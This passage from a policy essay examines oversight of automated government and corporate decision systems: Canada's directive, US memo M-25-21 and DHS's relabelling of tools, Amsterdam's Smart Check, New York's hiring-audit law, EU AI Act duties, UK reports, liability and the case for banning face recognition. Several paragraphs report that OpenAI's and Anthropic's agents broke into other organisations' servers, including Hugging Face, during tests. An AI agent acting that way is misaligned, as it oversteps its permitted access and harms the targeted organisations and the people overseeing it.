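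The Canadian scheme has the advantage of turning a vague duty to consider risk into specific obligations that an outsider can check. A journalist can read the published answers and ask why a department described its decisions as easily reversible. But the safeguard at the higher levels is a human decision-maker, and the directive does not require the department to show that this person can catch the system's errors. The department needs outside approval for the system only at Level IV.

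By late 2025, Canadian departments had published a few dozen assessments, while a new government register listed more than 400 AI systems. Many of those systems make no decisions about people, which probably explains most of the difference, but outsiders still can't easily tell which systems should have been assessed.

### The American memorandum

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21, sets rules for AI in US federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that supervises those agencies, issued the memo on 3 April 2025. It replaced a memo from the Biden administration but kept many of the safeguards.

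The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, assessing immigrants and detecting benefit fraud. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

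An agency has seven duties for each high-impact use:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions
- complete an impact assessment before deployment, covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on civil liberties
- monitor it for harm and declining performance
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
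- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. This resembles Green's first stage, except that the agency does not have to test whether its human reviewers are effective. The memo has no equivalent of his second stage. The public can comment on a system but cannot block it, and the memo creates no rights that the public could enforce.

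The memo also excludes national security systems and software that only follows rules written by people. A federal agency could therefore average people's incomes as Robodebt did without doing any of the seven things on the list.

An agency can postpone or avoid the duties for a high-impact use in two ways. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in size and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary.

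Agencies had a year to comply. After 3 April 2026, they had to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the minimum requirements.

### The deadline of April 2026

The trade publication FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found mixed results. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems and retired another four or moved them back to an earlier stage. These are modest signs that a deadline can make an agency stop using a system, although a completed form does not prove that the work behind it was good.

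The Department of Energy had classed two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as high-impact. It then exempted both from the rules for high-impact uses by reclassifying them, without changing the system. The reclassification may well have been correct, since decisions about people's rights are seldom based on an office assistant. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the monitoring rules were unfinished and nobody had completed an independent review.

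Hardly any agencies used the formal waiver. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. If an agency can avoid the duties by deciding that they do not apply, it has little reason to ask for a waiver, which requires annual renewal and a report to the White House.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection, published nothing by the deadline. Much of the department had been shut down for more than 50 days in a budget dispute, which may explain some of the delay. But agencies had known about the date for a year, and about similar requirements since March 2024.

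### Systems that Homeland Security relabelled

DHS's annual inventory of AI uses, published in January 2026, listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS therefore exempted nearly half of these 97 uses.

DHS usually justified exempting a tool by saying that the software only supports a decision that a person makes. One exempted tool is ELITE, which ICE uses to find people it may want to deport. It extracts addresses from records such as arrest histories and warrants. DHS argued that the tool produces only addresses. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), DHS also argued that officers check each lead before deciding what to do.

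In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that an officer cannot review an output without being influenced by it. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that often opposes the Trump administration in court. Her best example is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what may be a person. DHS exempted the tower because it "merely alerts" agents, but agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

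DHS is right that the definition must exclude some tools, or web searches and maps would count as high-impact whenever they influenced an officer. Froude also goes too far in suggesting that people can't judge a computer's output independently, since Allegheny's call screeners often did. However, the memo requires only that an output be *a* principal basis for an action, so there can be others. A sensible test is whether the officer would have gone to that place, or looked for that person, without the software. If not, the output is a principal basis. By this test, the tower's output qualifies almost every time it sends agents to somebody they had not seen. ELITE's output probably qualifies when it supplies an address that officers did not have and they go there. A wrong address could also bring armed officers to a stranger's home before anyone can correct it.

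The argument predates the current administration. An earlier analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, criticised DHS for treating human review of a tool's output as grounds for exempting the tool under the Biden-era rules, even when the output might contribute to a prosecution.

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had by then filled in most of the missing information for high-impact uses, but had also removed some existing information. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its description of the safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the duties, and also deleted its safeguard entries.

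Not every change in the update was evasive. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, moved one of its tools up to high-impact. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It also retired a tool for screening job applicants that it had introduced only in January. DHS did not explain either retirement, so the new duties may not have prompted them, but both tools would have needed the full set of safeguards to stay in use.

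### Mobile Fortify's paperwork

ICE accepted that Mobile Fortify, its face recognition app, was high-impact. It began using the app on 20 May 2025, seven weeks after the memo came out. Eight months later, according to the January inventory, ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had not identified the app's potential effects. It had no finished system for monitoring harm, no fail-safe and no way for a person to contest a match. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, but the memo requires the assessment "before deploying" a system, and a later one is of little use to people whom officers have already scanned.

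ICE was also poorly placed to assess the app. According to the DHS inventory, as quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind it. Customs and Border Protection runs the matching systems. Buying or borrowing a model is normal, but ICE could have tested the app under the conditions in which its officers use it on people in the street.

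In the later inventory, the entry on monitoring reads: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes notes that DHS gave no results or error rate. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, nevertheless argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of openness. An inventory can contain all the required information without showing how often the app names the wrong person.

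DHS has since made exceptions easier to grant. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a revised directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that these waivers need no review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to the public and no end date. Waivers must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so the directive does not cancel M-25-21. But the officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the department, can waive its ban on improper large-scale surveillance.

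### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of what critics ask for. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the city wanted a fair model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The model, Smart Check, scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. The city consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained access to the model and its test results, and published an account in June 2025.

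The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. The developers changed the weights of the past cases in the training data, which largely removed the difference in tests. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding mistakes. The city abandoned it that November.

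Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The first figure is an estimate, because existing staff did much of the work.

There are good reasons to call the project a waste. The council of welfare recipients opposed it from early on, and the city could have saved the money by listening to them. Some applicants went through an unnecessary investigation during the pilot. The project also produced no working system, which suggests that a fair and useful fraud model may be harder to build than the project's supporters assumed.

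But the council objected to the whole idea of scoring applicants, and could not have known that the bias would reverse, which only a trial on new applications could reveal. The total cost of €535,000 would cover the minimum €30,000 payment for fewer than 18 victims of the childcare scandal, which affected tens of thousands of parents. If testing could have prevented even a small part of that scandal, this was a cheap test. The assessment succeeded even though the model failed, but it would have been more successful if the city had run a small trial before spending so much on development.

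Dropping the model did not make the old process fair. Caseworkers still choose whom to investigate, and the city should test their choices for bias as carefully as it tested the model's output.

### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt Royal Commission proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government. Agencies would make their algorithms public, tell people when they use automation, explain in plain language how it works and give people a clear way to challenge a decision. The Commission also proposed an auditing body that would check for fairness and bias as well as technical faults.

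Progress has been slow. In November 2024, the Attorney-General's Department asked for public comments on a framework. At the end of 2025, more than two years after the Commission reported, Australia still had neither a general law on automated government decisions nor the auditing body. A government policy took effect that December and requires agencies to assess the impact of certain AI uses, but like M-25-21, it is an internal policy aimed at AI rather than automation in general.

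One new legal duty does cover simple software. From 10 December 2026, organisations subject to Australia's Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. Under this rule, the department behind Robodebt would have had to disclose that its computers used income data, but not that they averaged it, which was the main flaw.

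### When an assessment can stop a system

Amsterdam tested Smart Check against the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on, so the model could fail the test. The politician responsible had promised residents a fair system and was willing to end the project when it did not produce one. ICE's assessment of Mobile Fortify could hardly have stopped the app, because officers already relied on it, ICE was assessing a tool it wanted, and there were no consequences when the paperwork was late.

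When a system's label determines which duties apply, the argument also shifts to whether the label is right. This is hard to avoid, because nobody wants a full assessment of every spelling checker. But the official who downgrades a system should not work for the programme that uses it, and the reasons should be public before the exemption takes effect. DHS did the opposite with its identity tool for travellers, whose safeguard entries were dropped when the label was removed.

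A rule also needs a consequence that does not depend on the agency's goodwill. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using systems that fall short, but leaves enforcement to them. The White House budget office could instead withhold money for a system until the agency had completed and published its assessment. An agency under political pressure might still write a dishonest assessment, just as Australian officials misled their Ombudsman, but people who knew better could read it and object.

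Agencies need pilots, because no assessment on paper would have found the reversed bias in Smart Check. But they must not be able to exempt a system already in service by calling it a pilot. Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check lasted three months and the city acted on the results, whereas ICE's licence-plate reader had been operational for months before it became a pilot.

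## Outside auditors, regulators and courts

Self-enforcement is a weak safeguard because organisations usually gain from the systems they are supposed to oversee. The Australian government expected large savings from Robodebt, Cigna kept the money whenever a doctor denied a claim, and Cruise risked losing its permits if regulators learned that its taxi had dragged a woman along the street. Outsiders must therefore be able to check what an organisation reports and hold it liable for failures it could have prevented.

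### What an outside audit needs

An outside auditor needs access to evidence that the organisation has not published, such as test results, activity logs and complaints, and to the staff who run the system. The auditor also needs standards fixed in advance, since without them the auditor can describe the system but not judge it. The auditor must be independent of the organisation. People who can act on the findings must be able to see them, which usually means publishing at least a summary.

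Auditors struggle to be independent because the organisation they audit normally chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. Auditors have more room for favourable interpretation when judging an AI system than when measuring smoke, so who pays them probably matters at least as much for AI.

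### A proposal for frontier AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to the companies that build the most capable models. Developers already let some outsiders test their models, but can heavily influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what the public learns. Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally before release. They would see confidential material such as training records and could interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a company could show the most sensitive documents to only a few auditors, on its own premises.

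The proposal defines four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more of the confidential evidence and rely less on the company's statements. At Level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception, but neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet.

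Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and a separate body would check the auditors' own work. Boards would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted version. Each conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed, since a model can change within days of an audit.

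The paper came out in January 2026. The attack on Hugging Face six months later is good evidence for auditing internal tests as well as products. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation of the attack, which shows why the terms of an audit matter. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing. The proposal's larger weakness is that a company can decline an audit unless a law, an insurer or a major customer requires one. The six companies in the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors, but not to accept the paper's terms.

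### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

| Need | What the law provides | What is missing |
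|---|---|---|
| Access | The employer must get an audit | The software vendor usually holds the model and training data, and the law does not bind the vendor |
| Criteria | The auditor compares selection rates by race and sex | No result counts as a fail |
| Independence | The auditor may have no financial stake in the employer | The employer chooses the auditor |
| Publication | The employer posts a summary on its website | The city keeps no central register |

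The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 200 of 400 men (50 per cent) and 90 of 300 women (30 per cent), the impact ratio for women is 0.6. A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases is that a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for investigation. Under Local Law 144, an employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect.

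For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 373 employers without a published audit had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law does not cover them. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a conclusion reached another way. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by treating the score as one factor among several, even if a competitor that relies more heavily on the same product needs one.

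Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may be fair, but employers with worse results also have a strong reason not to publish them. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, so an employer may find it cheaper to hide a bad audit or never commission one.

Applicants cannot sue under New York City's AI hiring law, so enforcement depends on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem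 in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to find out why it received so few complaints. These refusals matter more than the promises, because applicants who never learn that software rejected them won't know to complain.

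The city could fix part of this cheaply by making every large employer declare in a public register whether and how it uses hiring software. A missing audit would then be easy to spot, and a false declaration would itself be an offence. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot currently tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination. In 2026 the city passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, which requires research into how such tools affect employees.

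### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more uses than New York's law and places duties on developers as well as deployers. Three of its articles deal most directly with oversight of high-risk systems.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject its outputs and stop it. If a system identifies people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule could have helped some of the people American police wrongly arrested, if the second person had looked at more than the same two pictures. However, EU or national law can exempt police and immigration authorities, which can detain someone because of a mistaken match.

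Article 26 requires deployers to appoint competent overseers, follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

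Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The assessment must identify who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to a national regulator, but does not need the regulator's approval to start using the system.

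None of these duties applies yet. The amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, developers and deployers will do much of the checking themselves. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems as "predominantly self-regulatory", in contrast to an EU law that makes very large online platforms pay for an independent audit every year. The Act does give national regulators the power to demand documents and order a system off the market. How well the Act works will depend on whether regulators have the staff to use that power without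 waiting for complaints.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The rules for developers of general-purpose models were not postponed. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate these companies and fine them up to 3 per cent of their annual sales. For a company with sales of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, several hundred times New York's maximum annual fine for a single violation.

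The Commission may soon use these powers over the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had broken into any organisation based in the EU.

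*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the agents were taking part in tests. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test meets this description once the agents are inside another company's servers. The companies could answer that they had intended to run a simulation and never chose to test anything in the real world. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

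If the exemption protects these two companies, the Act will have little force during the stage of development that produced the most serious known incident involving AI agents.

### The Joint Committee's report in Britain

Britain has no general AI law. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls the existing legal position "patchy and confused". The committee has members from both Houses and several parties.

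*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises the gaps in British oversight of AI. The law mostly applies once somebody is using a system, so regulators cannot test it beforehand or block its release. The AI Security Institute can examine new models only if developers agree. People often do not know that AI has influenced a decision about them, which makes the decision hard to challenge. At least 13 regulators deal with some aspect of AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

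The committee also complains that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability to their customers. Suppose a council pays £50,000 a year for software that assesses applications for housing. The contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fee, and a fault in the model leads to £2 million in compensation claims. The developer could have found the fault but pays only £50,000. The council has to pay the remaining £1.95 million, although it could not inspect the model and may have had no power to negotiate the contract.

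Some of the responsibility belongs with the deployer. A developer cannot control, for example, whether a police force checks an alibi or an insurer gives its doctors time to read a claim. The committee allows for this by proposing duties for every organisation in the supply chain that vary with its role and the seriousness of the risk.

The committee's main demand is an AI Bill, which the previous prime minister's government promised in a narrower form in July 2024. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and the most dangerous uses would be illegal. Organisations would have to tell people when they use AI in ways that significantly affect them, and explain what it does. A single independent regulator would take complaints, monitor harm and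 punish offenders. The committee also wants clearer rules on automated decisions, because having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful.

The government's reply was due by 14 November. The Open Rights Group, a campaign group, complained in its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, that none had appeared. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had written to another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping all possible interventions under consideration (Narayan, 2026). That committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, reaches similar conclusions about the most advanced models and lists ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently or report incidents, and the government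 has no power to halt a dangerous release.

A new regulator would not be enough by itself. Regulators told the Joint Committee in February that they needed more money and closer cooperation as well as legal powers. New York's department had the authority to look for violations but seldom did, and a British regulator with too few staff would probably be no more active.

### State laws in America

American states have gone further than Congress in regulating AI in the private sector, but their laws differ in what they cover and who can enforce them. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note that the amendments also prohibit discriminatory uses. This makes the Illinois law stronger than New York City's, which requires employers to measure bias but not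 to remove it.

Colorado passed a much broader law in May 2024. It covered important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care, and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would have to assess each system every year and offer people an appeal, with human review where feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Businesses objected to the cost, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the start from February 2026 to the end of June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump criticised the law by name in an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

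Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require an independent audit, so outsiders still depend heavily on what the companies and their staff choose to report. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on older, more general laws. Those laws can apply to conduct that legislators did not foresee, but the court has to decide afterwards what the company should have done.

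### How liability works, and where it fails

Liability can make an organisation more careful even if no inspector visits. A company that expects to pay for the injuries its system causes has a financial reason to find the faults first. Its insurer has the same reason, and can demand evidence of proper testing before selling the company a policy.

The effect of liability depends on how much of the harm the company expects to pay for. The earlier example had a $1 million safeguard against a one-in-ten accident that would cost the company $2 million and other people $20 million. A company that had to compensate everyone would buy the safeguard. If it expected to pay for only a quarter of the other people's losses, its average loss would be $700,000 a year, so it would not. In this example, liability prevents the accident only if the company expects to pay for more than 40 per cent of the harm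 to others.

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for injured people to recover their losses. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or its role in the injury is likely. The developer can also be liable for faults it introduces in a later update, and no contract can remove its liability to the injured person.

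The directive could therefore give a European patient injured by faulty surgical software a much better chance in court than its 1985 predecessor did. But the new directive covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss, and excludes property and data used purely for professional purposes. It would not compensate a job applicant for discrimination or a benefit claimant for a false debt. Hugging Face could not use it either, because only individuals can claim. The Commission proposed a second directive to help people sue over a wider range of harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

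People cannot use even a generous law if they do not know they have been harmed. If biased software screens a woman out of a job, she sees a polite rejection and cannot compare her result with those of other applicants. Kimberlee Williams was in a similar position after her arrest in Oklahoma, because the police hid their use of face recognition from the court.

Harm can also be spread so thinly that it isn't worth anyone's while to sue alone. If an insurer's software wrongly costs 100,000 customers $60 each, the insurer gains $6 million, but it makes no sense for any one customer to hire a lawyer to recover $60. A class action can combine the claims if the customers find out and the court allows it, but that can take years, as it did with the claims over MiDAS.

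Other victims, like the patients suing over the TruDi system, know they were hurt but may struggle to prove that software was the cause. English courts will face the same difficulty. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes non-binding guidance from a group of legal experts on how existing English law applies to accidental harm from AI. The experts think the law is flexible enough to deal with such cases, but A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that evidence and causation will be central to them. The experts also expect contracts to be the main way of deciding who pays, which does little to help a customer who had to accept the developer's terms.

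An auditor or regulator can deal with some of these harms much better than a court can. An auditor can find a bias that no applicant could see, and a regulator's order to correct the software helps people who would never have sued.

### Paperwork and the advantage of size

Critics of outside regulation argue that it produces paperwork without making AI systems safer, and that it protects large companies from competition. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A €100,000 audit would cost a firm with annual revenue of €1 million 10 per cent of that revenue, but would cost a firm with revenue of €10 billion only 0.001 per cent.

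The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, provides some evidence for this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators paid the most attention.

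European legislators have partly accepted the criticism. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the July amendments as an attempt to simplify the AI Act and reduce its burden. The amendments include lighter duties for small and medium-sized firms. Britain's Joint Committee also wants fewer duties for low-risk systems and no unjustified burdens on business.

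Reducing duties for small companies is risky, because a firm with 20 employees can sell software that screens a million job applicants. How much checking a system needs depends more on how many people it affects and how badly an error could harm them than on the size of the company. A small firm with a risky product could get help paying for an audit rather than be exempted from it.

The complaint about paperwork is strongest when nobody checks whether the documents are accurate. New York's department accepted audits in which the Comptroller easily found problems, so employers had little reason to commission better ones. An inspector could run a sample of applications through the software and compare the results with the published figures. This would add almost no paperwork for honest employers, and it would catch those whose audits were wrong.

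## Two opposite objections: ban it, or leave it alone

Other critics object to more oversight itself, not just to the paperwork. Some are campaigners who believe certain systems are wrong even when they work perfectly, so nobody should run them, even under supervision. Others think the software already does better than people and that oversight mostly delays the benefits.

### The argument for a ban

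In August 2026 EFF and seven other groups wrote to Nottinghamshire Police, calling for an immediate halt to live face recognition. The force had described the technology as "just another tool to fight crime", but Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, calls it "a major escalation of surveillance that treats everyone as a suspect". In November Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to the Metropolitan Police's trial of face recognition on phones, partly because officers can scan people without their consent.

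These groups don't want to ban all automated decisions. For most of them, EFF asks for openness, due process and impact assessments. The argument for treating live face recognition differently has four premises:

1. Some uses harm people when they work exactly as intended. A camera that correctly names everyone at a union meeting has made no mistake.
2. Greater accuracy does not reduce this harm, and may increase it.
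3. Oversight catches errors and abuse, so it has nothing to correct here.
4. Supervision makes the use look respectable, which helps it spread.

Campaigners conclude that legislators should prohibit such uses. In her foreword to *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper by Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) for the Open Rights Group, the Green MP Siân Berry calls for bans on only the most dangerous uses. The paper mainly recommends oversight, including audits, approvals limited to a stated purpose, and approvals that expire. Berry supports those measures too.

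### What Article 5 prohibits

The EU has accepted part of this argument. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some uses outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher. The list below gives some of the main banned uses.

| Prohibited use | What remains legal |
|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searching for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
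| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone | Supporting a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Medical and safety uses |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a database | No exception |

According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the EU's bans on two more kinds of software start on 2 December 2026. One covers software that makes child sexual abuse material, and the other covers software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. An audit showing that such software worked reliably would not be a reason to allow it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same amending law postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, so the EU moved towards both the critics who want bans and those who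 want AI left alone.

The EU's ban on live face recognition still needs oversight because it has exceptions. A judge or independent authority must normally approve police use of an exception beforehand, although in an emergency officers can start first and apply within 24 hours. The ban, in Article 5, also doesn't cover filming a crowd and identifying people a week later. A separate rule in Article 26 forbids untargeted searches of recordings that have no link to a crime, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027. Until then, people have to rely on data protection law.

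### A perfectly accurate camera at a protest

Suppose a facial recognition camera correctly identifies all 10,000 people at a peaceful march, and the police keep the list. A senior officer approves each use, an auditor checks who has opened the list, and anyone who misuses it loses their job. These safeguards don't restore the marchers' anonymity. A civil servant who worries about her career may still stay at home, and she has good reason to, because a later government could replace the overseers and keep the list.

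A stricter overseer could order the police to look only for people wanted for violent crimes and to delete every other face immediately. That would be much easier to defend, but the overseer would have made the system acceptable by banning its original purpose, which was to identify everyone on camera.

So the third premise is too strong, because oversight includes the power to stop a system as well as to correct its errors. But the campaigners are right about this use, because no supervision makes a list of everyone at a peaceful protest acceptable. Police looking for a violent person in the crowd can search for that one face instead.

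A Russian case is similar to the example. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this online and correctly identified him. They apparently used face recognition to do this, and later to find him in the metro. A court fined him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

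### The Metropolitan Police win in court

The fourth premise, that supervision helps a technology spread, is harder to test. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo's case against the Metropolitan Police, which they lost on 21 April 2026, offers some evidence. According to the High Court's judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion, not that live face recognition was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate.

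The judges found the policy clear enough. It allows the cameras in crime or missing-person hotspots, in operations to protect events and important sites, and where police have intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be present. Officers must also consider whether the cameras would deter lawful protest.

A clear rule can still be broad. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) describes how police define a crime hotspot. They divide London into hexagons, score each one on three years of crime data, and count those in the top quarter of each local command's territory as hotspots. Because the ranking is relative, about a quarter of the hexagons would qualify even in a very safe area.

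Afterwards the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, said, "our use of Live Facial Recognition is lawful and supported by strong safeguards", quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page observes that the ruling has strengthened arguments for using the technology more widely, although the judges did not decide whether the cameras were necessary and declined to consider permanent ones. This supports the campaigners' fear that people will mistake approval of the rules for approval of the technology. It is weaker evidence that the rules caused the cameras to spread, since police were already expanding their use. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

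### How far the argument for bans reaches

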